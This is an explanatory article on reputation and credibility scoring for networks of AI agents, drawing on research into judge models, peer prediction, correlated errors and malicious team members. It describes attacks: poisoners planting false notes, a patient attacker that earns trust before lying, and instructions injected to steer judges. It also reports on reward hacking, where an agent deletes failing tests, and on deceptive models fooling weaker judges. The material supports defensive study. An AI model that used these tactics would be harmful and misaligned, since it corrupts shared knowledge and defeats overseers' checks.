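The proof tracks the total weight of all the sources, which starts at N. In a round where the network is likely to err, wrong sources hold much of the weight, so the penalties reduce the total considerably. But the total always includes the best source, whose weight after L errors is (1 − η)^L. If the network's expected number of errors exceeded the bound, the total would fall below the weight of that one source, which is impossible.

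Crude attackers cause fewer errors than the bound permits. If one source is always right and the other 99 are always wrong, the network's expected total is about seven errors. After ten rounds, each liar's weight is 1/1,024 of what it was at the start. A patient attacker can do more damage. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a forecaster with one honest and one malicious expert, and finds that the malicious one can cause extra losses by choosing its answers as the game unfolds. The bound allows for this because, with a fixed η, it permits the network more errors than the best source, by a margin that grows with L. An adaptive version of the method resisted the malicious expert better.

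A network can also follow the weighted majority instead of a randomly chosen source. This makes its answers predictable but doubles the guaranteed limit on errors, to about 48 in the example. The basic method also doesn't benefit from known liars as log-odds voting does, but for yes-or-no questions a network can fix this by adding, for each source, an imaginary one that always gives the opposite answer. That doubles N to 200 but raises the second term of the bound only from 9.2 to 10.6.

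The guarantee requires that the network learn the truth after each round and that every source answer every question. A shared store seldom meets either condition, because nobody tests most notes and often only one agent has written about a given library. The bound is also relative to the best source, so it guarantees little when all the sources are poor.

An accuracy-based score treats a trivial error the same as a disastrous one. Arora and colleagues allow errors to have different losses, but no loss can exceed 1. If a network assigns a loss of 1 to wiping a hospital's database and 0.001 to a typing mistake, the term ln N ÷ η still allows an expected loss equal to about nine wiped databases. For errors that must never happen, the network needs a separate safeguard, such as testing the advice in an isolated copy of the system.

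### Separate scores by subject

A single score treats an agent as equally reliable on every topic. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compared this with a separate score for each skill. They used published results from 14 agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o, that each attempted the same 168 tasks in seven kinds of app. The best agent overall succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each kind of app would have raised this to 54.2%. Xia and Wang identified the best agents from the same results they used to measure success, so a network that had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

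Splitting an agent's record by subject leaves little evidence for each subject. Ten checked notes across five subjects average only two per subject. Xia and Wang therefore count a result on a related subject as a fraction of a direct result. Suppose an agent got 19 of 20 database notes right and its only networking note wrong. If a database result counts for a tenth of a networking result, the agent's networking score is (0.1 × 19 + 0) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 1), or about 0.63.

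In simulations where the agents differed widely and each had one result per skill, this kind of borrowing reduced the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%. It helped little when there was plenty of direct evidence, and it made the choices slightly worse when the skills were unrelated.

Attackers can also exploit borrowing. An agent with one perfect result in an easy subject and no results in a hard one inherits a perfect score in the hard one, because there are no direct results to average it with. In Xia and Wang's test, an agent that had succeeded at a note-taking task but had no ability at phone tasks received all the phone tasks, displacing every honest agent. Limiting the number of easy results did not help, since a single one was enough. The attack stopped working when agents needed at least one direct result in a subject before they could borrow from other subjects.

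The starting counts of the Beta score would mean an attacker needs more easy successes. If each easy success adds 0.1 to α, the first gives the agent a score of 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 0.52, in the hard subject. The agent would need 24 to reach 0.77.

Some systems track reputation by topic without a fixed list of subjects. *TrustFlow* (2026) represents an agent's reputation as a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the agent is trusted on, and matches it to the topic of a request. Cairn has optional separate ratings for seven qualities, including accuracy, speed, cost and safety. These can show that a source is slow but accurate, whereas a single combined score would make it look mediocre.

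### The starting score of a newcomer

A score of 0.5 can mean that a source is new or that it has been right 50 times out of 100. Cairn therefore reports its confidence next to the score and treats an unrated source as having no signal. It does not recommend sources with a confidence below 0.3, but an agent that asks about one still receives its score.

A newcomer's influence differs greatly between the two methods. Log-odds voting gives no weight to a source with a score of 0.5, so a newcomer that starts there has no influence until it builds a record. Multiplicative weights starts every source at a weight of 1. With η = 1/2, a newcomer that joined late at this weight would have 1,024 times the influence of an existing source that had made ten mistakes. A network that admits members while it is running therefore needs a separate rule for their starting weight.

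If newcomers start at the average accuracy of existing members, the starting counts can outweigh their real results. In the example of the hundred agents, honest agents are right 98% of the time, and starting counts of α = 49 and β = 1 would match this. These counts are equivalent to 50 imaginary results, so even after all ten of the hundredth agent's notes had failed, its score would still be 49 ÷ 60, or 0.82.

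A better starting point would reflect that most newcomers are good and a few are very bad. Suppose it is known that one agent in a hundred writes only false notes and that the others are wrong 2% of the time. One false note from a randomly chosen agent raises the probability that the agent is a bad one from 1% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Two checks are enough here because the two kinds of agent have such different error rates. A poisoner that mixes true notes with false ones would take longer to identify.

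The opposite policy, a low starting score, delays honest newcomers. The low score can also become permanent, because a source that nobody reads collects no results. A network can prevent this by testing a few notes from each newcomer before other agents rely on them. All of these policies assume that a newcomer really is new. Jøsang and Ismail state that their system relies on members being unable to change identity.

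### Malice and honest error

A reputation score depends only on an agent's record of true and false notes, so a poisoner and a careless agent who have each contributed eight true notes and two false ones on the same dates have the same score. A low score is therefore poor evidence of an attack. When Chard and colleagues had a model rate the comments of 5,000 agents on a social network, most of the low scorers were lazy or self-promoting.

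Very low accuracy on yes-or-no questions looks more suspicious, since a source that is only guessing should still be right about half the time. But an honest agent working from an outdated manual can also be wrong on nearly every question about the new version.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MiniRep* that past results are an even weaker guide when models debate and produce a joint answer, because whether the team was right does not show what each member contributed. A malicious agent with a capable model can also answer honestly until its reputation is high. MiniRep, their scoring system, therefore keeps separate records of an agent's long-term quality, its recent quality and any suspicious behaviour, such as an attempt to override instructions. The record of suspicious behaviour comes closer to measuring intent, although an honest agent misled by an injected instruction could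 show the same signs.

The cause of a source's past errors may not matter much for deciding whether to rely on its next note, but it matters more when the network decides what to do about the source. An honest agent with an outdated manual needs the new one, and once it has it, its old errors are a poor guide to its future notes. If the network also resets a poisoner's record after this kind of correction, the poisoner can continue without its past errors counting against it.

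## Who decides whether a contribution was accurate?

Every reputation formula starts from a list of contributions already marked right or wrong. In a shared store, somebody has to make that list. The network can test a contribution or wait for an outcome, have a model judge it, compare several members' reports, or ask people to review it.

| Method | Cost | Delay | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
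| Checkable outcome | Computing time for a test, almost nothing for a forecast | Seconds for code, often months for a forecast | An entry passes the test and is still false |
| Judge model | A few seconds of computing per entry | Seconds | Fluent falsehoods, hidden instructions, false beliefs that judge and author share |
| Agreement among peers | Several members have to examine the same entry | Until enough of them have done so | Copying, collusion, shared mistakes |
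| Human review | Expert time, usually the most expensive | Hours to weeks | Misreading, disagreement, more entries than reviewers can handle |

### Tests and other outcomes

A coding agent that follows a note soon finds out whether its program runs, however persuasive the note was. Forecasts can also be checked against what happens, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster who gave a probability. A common solution is to average the forecaster's Brier scores over many forecasts. Each score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% therefore scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

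A program can run successfully even when the advice was wrong. Many programs silently ignore settings they do not recognise, so an agent that adds the hundredth agent's nonexistent setting may report that the advice worked because its program ran. Correct advice can also seem wrong if the program fails because of some other fault on the machine.

Agents can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that has to repair a program might delete the test that the program fails. The safety startup Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9%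 for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a network judges accuracy by whether tests pass, agents that cheat could earn high scores for work they didn't do.

### Judge models

Many entries come with no test, and a judge model is the cheapest substitute. On Cairn, the rating platform, a small model can read each tool call with an excerpt of its result and submit a rating. Chard and colleagues describe the added cost as negligible next to that of the call. Because the excerpt may contain text that steers the judge, the scoring guide reserves the lowest score for attempts to give instructions. Like other filters for commands, this rule misses a note that is false but contains no instructions.

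Chard and colleagues tried such a judge on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They had the open model Gemma-4-31B rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters, for a total of 14,966 ratings. The judge separated the agents clearly, with 73% averaging above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. The low group scored 0.73 for good faith but only 0.23 for quality of reasoning. Three ratings per agent are little evidence, so Cairn's formula moved no agent's reputation more than 0.07 from the neutral 0.5.

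An agent's average rating had almost no relation to its karma, the points it had collected on the platform (r = 0.02, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Median karma was 117 in the low-rated group and 116 in the high-rated group. Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity, which carries almost no information about trustworthiness. That is plausible, but the study had no ground truth. The same correlation would appear if the judge's ratings reflected something other than accuracy, such as how tidy the arguments were.

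A second judge, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments again, and its ratings correlated with the first judge's at r = 0.85. The two agreed most at the extremes and least on mixed comments, where they differed by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is good evidence that the ratings are not random but much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because two models that both favour fluent writing will agree on a comment that is fluent but false. Any judge that only reads the note can find a nonexistent setting just as plausible as a real one.

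Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how shared false beliefs affect one model's grading of another. They graded models on multiple-choice questions, using one model's own answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. In a knowledge network, a judge like this would penalise the specialists whose knowledge the network most needs.

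Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of judge and author against known answers. Suppose a judge approves 95% of true notes and 30% of false ones. If a share q of an author's notes are true, then

approval rate = 0.95 × q + 0.30 × (1 − q), so q = (approval rate − 0.30) ÷ 0.65.

The hundredth agent, whose notes are all false, would have an expected approval rate of 30%. Uncorrected, that rate would make the agent look 30% accurate, whereas the corrected estimate is zero. But the correction works only if the judge approves 30% of this agent's false notes. A network that measured the judge's approval rate on honest mistakes would underestimate it for a poisoner who writes to convince.

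A weak judge can fail to tell a capable deceiver from an honest contributor. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) compared models told to answer honestly with copies told to deceive. When these models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores identified the honest ones less accurately than random guessing. Any credibility score based on such verdicts has the same problem.

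### People, and material that is hard to judge

Human reviewers may know things that a judge model doesn't, but they also disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. Nobody can quickly test whether a proposal is worth pursuing, so the study treated the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

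Before discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, close to chance. It rose to 68% for scores given after a discussion and with strong self-reported confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A second look therefore improves human review but takes more expert time.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best on general tests of agents.

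With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed the question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. These results measure agreement with researchers, whose favourite proposal could still fail. But a network that let current models judge such material would add a lot of noise to its members' scores.

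### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Companies that pay crowds of workers to label images have long faced the same difficulty. Tahmasebian (2021) explains in *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks* that expert labels are often too slow or costly, so software has to infer the right answers from workers who contradict each other. The navigation app Waze does this with drivers' traffic reports, some of which are careless. A driver might also report a false jam to keep a road clear.

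In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each source's reliability together, without any ground truth. They had in mind doctors who disagree about the same patient. The idea is that a source that usually agrees with reliable sources is probably reliable too. Repeated rounds of estimation can resolve the apparent circularity.

Suppose five agents examine six notes and mark each as true (T) or false (F). The last two columns show the accuracy the method assigns each agent in two successive rounds.

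| Agent | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Note 5 | Note 6 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | F | T | F | T | F | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| B | T | F | T | F | T | F | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| C | T | F | T | F | T | T | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| D | T | T | F | F | F | T | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| E | F | F | F | T | T | T | 0.50 | 0.375 |

The method starts from the majority verdicts, under which note 6 is true by three votes to two. It then counts each agent's matches with these verdicts. A and B each match five of the six, C matches all six, and D and E each match three. To get the accuracies for round 1, the method adds 1 to both the matches and the mismatches, as in the Beta score.

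Next, the method recalculates every verdict by multiplying odds, as in log-odds voting. An accuracy of 0.75 gives odds of 3 to 1, 0.875 gives 7 to 1, and 0.5 gives 1 to 1, which has no effect. On note 6, A and B contribute 3 × 3 = 9 in favour of false, while C, D and E contribute 7 × 1 × 1 = 7 in favour of true, so the verdict changes to false. The other five verdicts stay the same.

In round 2, A and B match all six verdicts, C matches five, and D and E match only two. With the new accuracies, the odds that note 6 is false are 7 × 7 against 3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 45 to 1. No more verdicts change, so the procedure stops. It overrules the majority on note 6 because D and E, who cast two of the three votes for true, agree with the others no more often than coin tosses would.

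This is a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method, which keeps a probability for each verdict instead of a firm decision and estimates separately how often a source mistakes each kind of answer for another. The separate rates matter in a store where most notes are true. In the example of the hundred agents, about 30 of the thousand notes are false, so an agent that approved every note unread would be right 97% of the time. Only its error rate on false notes, which would be 100%, would show that it wasn't checking them.

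The same table also fits the opposite interpretation, in which all six verdicts are reversed and A and B are always wrong. The method chooses between the two by starting from the majority's verdicts. If most raters are dishonest in the same way, it will settle on the wrong interpretation and give those raters the highest scores.

It also assumes that sources err independently, meaning that once the true answer is known, one agent's mistake should not make another's more likely. A and B gave identical answers throughout. They may be two careful agents, or B may copy A. If B copies A, the odds of 45 to 1 would be unjustified, because the case against note 6 would rest on A alone, and A's record on the other five notes is identical to C's.

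### Copied confirmations and shared mistakes

Suppose each agent that checks a note is three times as likely to confirm it when it is true as when it is false. One confirmation then triples the odds that the note is true, and five independent confirmations multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. If four of the five agents copied the first, all five confirmations together only triple the odds.

If a doubtful note starts with a 10% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 9), independent confirmations would raise that chance to 96%, but copied ones would raise it to only 25%. The number of confirmations is the same in both cases, so the network needs provenance records that show whether each agent ran its own test or only read what others wrote.

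Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes if their models have learnt the same false things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

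Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Switching suppliers therefore only partly solves the problem, and may help less as models improve. Outsiders also can't always tell which models are linked. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

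Two models may choose the same wrong answer just because it is plausible, so random choice is too low a baseline for detecting a link between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore sets each pair's baseline by estimating how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This helps identify models that are unusually alike. But when a network is deciding whether to believe a note, agreement on a wrong answer can mislead it regardless of whether the cause is shared training or a plausible mistake.

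A rough calculation shows how much shared errors weaken corroboration. If two models are each right on 80% of four-choice questions, the odds that an answer from one model alone is right are 4 to 1. If the models err independently, both are right 64% of the time and they share a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 48 to 1. But if both are wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they are both right 72% of the time and share a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, so the odds are only 10 to 1.

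More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A network could have used the best model only if it already had evidence of which model was best, such as results on earlier questions with known answers.

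Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77. For n forecasts with equal error variance and an average correlation of r, the average is as good as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Three models at r = 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 forecasts, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Three people at r = 0.2, within the typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives for human forecasters, would be worth 2.1. Part of the correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is also loose unless they answered equally surprising questions.

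If one agent tests the advice in a note and another merely finds it plausible, only the first has collected new evidence about the library. A network that counts confirmations should therefore give much less weight to a second model's agreement than to a second independent test. X's Community Notes instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

### Peer prediction

Paying members for simple agreement also works poorly, because a member can earn more by guessing the popular answer than by reporting what it found. Peer prediction pays a member according to how well its report helps to predict someone else's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for cases where nobody ever learns the truth. It relies on honest observers of the same thing knowing something about what the others observed.

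Qiu and colleagues adapted a later version to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability that one participant will give a particular answer. It then reads another participant's answer and makes a new estimate. The author of the answer it has just read receives

score = ln(probability after reading ÷ probability before reading).

Suppose agents A and B have both tested a note, and B has reported that it is false. The expert gives B's report a probability of 50% before reading A's report and 80% afterwards. A scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If A's report had misled the expert into lowering its estimate to 30%, A would have scored about −0.51. If A writes the same thing about every note, the estimate does not change and A scores zero. The expert can make these estimates without knowing whether the note is true, because it only has to recognise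 when one report makes another more likely.

When everyone else is honest, honesty is also A's best strategy on average. Economists call this an equilibrium, because no single member can gain by changing its behaviour. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that peer prediction has many equilibria, and that uninformative ones can give rewards at least as high as the honest one. If rewards depend only on how well reports match, agents that call every note true will agree perfectly without reading anything.

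The logarithmic score avoids this problem by giving no reward for a constant answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty. They assume that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, although a large and varied enough pool can approximately replace this assumption. They also assume that each agent has no information beyond its private answer. Real agents could all base their reports on something easier to see, such as whether a note includes sample code. Their reports would then vary from note to note and predict each other well without showing whether the notes were accurate.

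The experiments are encouraging within these limits. Qiu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert about one-sixtieth of its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. When used only to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, the scores still worked with participants more than 100 times the expert's size.

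Peer prediction takes a moderate amount of computing, not much more per model than a judge does. Using it to score two models on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours of processor time on specialised chips, while a judge took 10 to 30 hours to score one model. But peer prediction needs several reports on the same question, so a shared store would often have to pay other agents to test a note.

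The training experiment was also a favourable setting, because four copies of one model produced the answers and only one copy was told to deceive. Honest copies predict each other well even when they all make the same mistake, so a high score is better evidence of honesty than of truth. The main proofs cover a participant that lies alone, not groups that coordinate their lies. A poisoner with several accounts could have them all report the same falsehood, and each report would then help to predict the others.

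## Do reputation scores protect teams of language models?

A single malicious model can lower a team's performance by a third or have no effect, depending on how the team combines its members' answers. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with five small models, each fine-tuned for a different kind of task, and added a sixth that they had made malicious. They tested eight ways of combining models on ten sets of questions covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

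To make a model malicious, the researchers told it to mislead, trained it on wrong answers, trained it with a reward for bad answers, or used steering, which means pushing its internal activity towards false statements while it ran. The table shows the largest drop in the team's score that any of these four versions caused, as a share of the team's average score without the malicious model. The figure for contrasting is an estimate from the published scores.

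| Method | How the team produces an answer | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Graph router | A small neural network picks one model for each question | 35.0% |
| Language-model router | A language model picks one model for each question | 21.7% |
| Trimmed merging | Software trims each model's learned changes and merges them into one model | 8.1% |
| Feedback | Models revise their answers after comments from others | 7.1% |
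| Contrasting | The best model chooses words, steering away from the worst model's choices | about 7% |
| Debate | Models read each other's answers and revise their own | 4.8% |
| Averaging | The team averages its members' scores for each possible next word | none |
| Greedy merging | Software merges models one by one, keeping only those that raise accuracy | none |

Routers did worst because only one model answers each question. If the router picks the malicious model, no other model's answer can offset it. Averaging gives that model only a fraction of the influence over each word, and greedy merging adds a model only if it passes a test.

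The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the steered model caused the routers' worst losses and the researchers did not test it with averaging or merging. However, they tested the model trained with a reward for bad answers with all eight methods. It reduced the routers' performance by 12.3% on average but did not harm averaging or greedy merging.

The steered model was also a crude attacker. It scored below 3% on eight of the ten tests on its own, so a few questions with known answers would have exposed it. Averaging and merging require access to each model's internals, and usually models that share a vocabulary or architecture. A network of agents with different owners can rarely meet either requirement.

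Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the malicious model from the routers, the debate and the feedback system. Some defences relied on the team itself. In debate and feedback, members voted on which models looked suspicious, and the routers used their second choice for some questions. In other defences, an outside supervisor, either a judge model or a model trained to score answers, disabled the lowest-scoring models. The team's own defences restored performance to about 92% of its original level on average, and supervisors restored it to about 97%.

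Most of that gap came from the routers. In debate, the steered model cut the score on a coding test from 87% to 78%, and both peer voting and supervisors brought the score back to about 84%. With the language-model router, the score on school maths problems fell from 58% to 42%. Choosing at random between the router's top two models raised the score only to 46%, while a judge raised it to 61%. Since 61% is above the score before the attack, the judge probably helped by removing weak honest models as well. On one safety test, the defences restored only 89% of the original performance on average.

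### A credibility score learnt from the team's results

None of these defences keeps a running score. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, let each agent's record build up as the team works. Every agent starts with a credibility of 0.5. After each question the team's answer earns a reward between −1 and 1, and each agent's credibility changes by the rule

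new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The contribution measures how much the agent influenced the answer, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the score of an agent that had half the influence on a completely wrong answer would fall from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.475. The rule resembles multiplicative weights, except that the reward goes to the whole team, so the system has to estimate each member's share.

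One way to measure each agent's contribution is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. Calculating it requires the reward for every possible combination of agents, and there are 32 combinations for five agents and more than a million for twenty. If the agents talk to each other, each smaller team would also have to hold its own discussion. For those cases, Ebrahimi and colleagues have a judge model read the transcript and estimate the contributions.

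Using a plain Shapley value in this rule would also give perverse results. Suppose an honest agent would earn a reward of 1 alone, a liar would earn −1 alone, and the two together would earn −1 because the liar prevails. If an empty team earns 0, the honest agent's Shapley value is 0.5 and the liar's is −1.5. Multiplying each by the team's reward of −1 lowers the honest agent's credibility and raises the liar's. The contribution therefore has to mean how much an agent influenced the result, for good or bad, as Ebrahimi and colleagues describe it.

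The two published rounds of scores follow a slightly different rule, in which credibility depends on whether an agent's contribution is above or below an equal share of 0.2. After one wrong answer, agents with a contribution of 0.4 lost about 2% of their credibility and agents with a contribution of zero gained about 2%. At that rate, an agent would need about 34 such failures to lose half its credibility. An agent could also gain credibility by contributing nothing when the team answers wrongly.

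A coordinator model reads each agent's answer and credibility, then produces the final answer. When the agents don't communicate, the software instead turns each answer into a vector, averages the vectors weighted by credibility, and returns the answer whose vector is closest to that average.

### Three adversaries among five agents

In the main tests, each team had two honest agents and three told to introduce subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model (Llama 3.2, Mistral or Qwen2.5), and the stronger GPT-4o mini was the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the coordinator with an identical one that did not see the credibility scores.

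When each agent could talk to a few random others, reputation scores raised accuracy on school maths problems from 65% to 75.5% for the Qwen team and from 39.5% to 47.5% for the Llama team. Across the models, subjects and two patterns of communication, most gains were between 5 and 26 percentage points, with one gain of 51 points and one loss of 7. When the Llama agents did not communicate, the scores added only 2 to 6 points.

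On multiple-choice questions in mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether the team had one adversary or four, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24%. That stability is encouraging, but random guessing among four options would score 25%.

Plain majority voting did better than the credibility system on the school maths problems and came second on the multiple-choice questions. A majority vote should fail when three of five voters are hostile, but it worked here because the adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, either to hide their intent or because the honest agents persuaded them. Adversaries that honest agents can persuade to give the right answer are a weak test of any defence. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the credibility system's lower score to the judge, which misjudged contributions more often when the reasoning was complex.

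The choice of judge mattered most in these tests. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge of the Qwen team, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 54%. The weaker judge misjudged what each model had contributed, and sometimes returned only two contribution scores for a team of five.

Even GPT-4o mini approved a lot of broken code on programming tasks, although it received a correct solution and a set of tests for each one. On a sample of 50 tasks, the teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single Llama agent solved 32% before it had communicated with other agents. The system would probably have done better if it had run the tests instead of having a model read them.

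Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if the system needs a judge that is better than its agents, it may be more effective to give the judge the question and do without the team. This is a serious objection to their design, which calls the judge twice for every question. The objection is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with runnable code, or where the judge examines only a sample and the resulting scores guide the team on everything else. It is also weaker in a shared store, because the agents have seen things on their own machines that no judge could work out from the question.

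### The pull of an agent that never changes its mind

A score applied to the final answers can come too late, because the liar may already have persuaded the honest agents. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, study the persuasion itself with a model that the sociologists Friedkin and Johnsen developed for human groups. Each agent has a belief, such as the probability it gives to a false answer, and updates it in every round of discussion:

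next belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average].

Here γ is how strongly the agent holds to its first belief, and α is how strongly it holds to its current one. The neighbours' average gives more weight to those the agent trusts more.

Suppose an honest agent starts with a belief of 0 in a lie and hears only from an attacker whose belief is always 1. With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the honest agent's belief is 0.40 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.62 after three, and it settles at 0.67. With γ = 0, the agent has no lasting attachment to its first belief, so its belief eventually rises to 1.

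The same happens in a larger team. If every honest agent has γ = 0 and the attacker never changes its position, the attacker eventually converts everyone connected to it, directly or through others. Lower trust in the attacker only delays this, unless trust falls to zero.

Trust becomes more useful when the honest agents keep some attachment to their first beliefs. In a team where everyone talks to everyone, with the same γ and α as before, the honest agents settle at a belief of 0.29 in the lie if the attacker gets a fifth of each agent's attention. They settle at 0.04 if it gets a fiftieth.

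But when an attacker is at the centre of a star, where the other agents talk only to it, its influence doesn't depend on its share of attention, because the others hear from no one else. Similarly, if the hundredth agent is the only one to have written about a library, ranking its note below others has no effect, because there are no other notes on that library.

To test the equation, Abedini and colleagues had agents discuss questions in ordinary language for ten rounds and report their beliefs as probabilities. The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these beliefs, depending on the language model and the questions. When they fitted it to the early rounds and used it to predict the last three, it still accounted for 77% to 97%. Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last few easier to predict.

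The attacks' success rates followed the predicted order. The researchers used questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker, and counted how often an agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In teams of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% when all the agents talked to each other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of a star. Adding honest agents generally lowered the rate. So did making them more stubborn and persuasive, but stubborn agents also find it harder to agree and can lead the team to adopt their mistakes.

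### Ten warm-up questions

Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to reduce trust in the attacker specifically. The system's owner gave agents questions with known answers and attached a trust score to each message in later discussions. Agents were instructed to use these scores as their main guide and to follow the most trusted agents. The test therefore avoids the problem Sarker and colleagues found, in which agents see scores but do not know how to use them.

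Under the warm-up rule, each agent answered ten questions and its trust score was then fixed at its accuracy squared, so an accuracy of 80% gave a score of 0.64. Under the sparse rule, every agent started at 0.5 and the owner updated the scores after a random fifth of the real questions. A combined rule started with the warm-up scores and then applied the sparse updates.

The table shows how often the attacker turned a right answer into a wrong one, averaged over its possible positions. The patient attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then started lying.

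| Model | No scores | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Combined, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The frozen warm-up scores worked best against an attacker that always lied, cutting its average success from 22% to 7%, compared with 12% for the sparse rule. But the same scores raised the patient attacker's average success to 73%, more than three times the rate without scores. This attacker could earn perfect trust in the warm-up, while honest agents lost trust for ordinary mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without scores and the easiest with them, perhaps because it most closely followed the instruction to rely on trusted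 agents.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that continued updates are an effective countermeasure. Updated scores work far better than frozen ones, but under the combined rule the patient attacker still had an average success rate of 22%, the same as with no scores. Two models did better than they did without scores, and three did worse. Against this attacker, the updates mostly repaired damage that the reputation system had caused. Unfortunately, the comparison doesn't test the sparse rule alone against the patient attacker, even though that rule has no warm-up to exploit.

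### Checking each message as well as the record

A defence can examine every new message instead of waiting for a trusted agent's score to fall. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that does this using a language model's attention weights as it processes each message. These weights determine how strongly each earlier piece of text affects what the model computes next. Messages with different faults tend to produce different patterns of attention.

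The researchers built a set of more than 20,000 messages, some sound and some with a single fault, which concerned factual accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity or writing quality. They passed each message through the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, averaged the attention it received into 32 numbers, and trained a simple statistical classifier for each kind of fault. The system blocks any message that at least one classifier flags.

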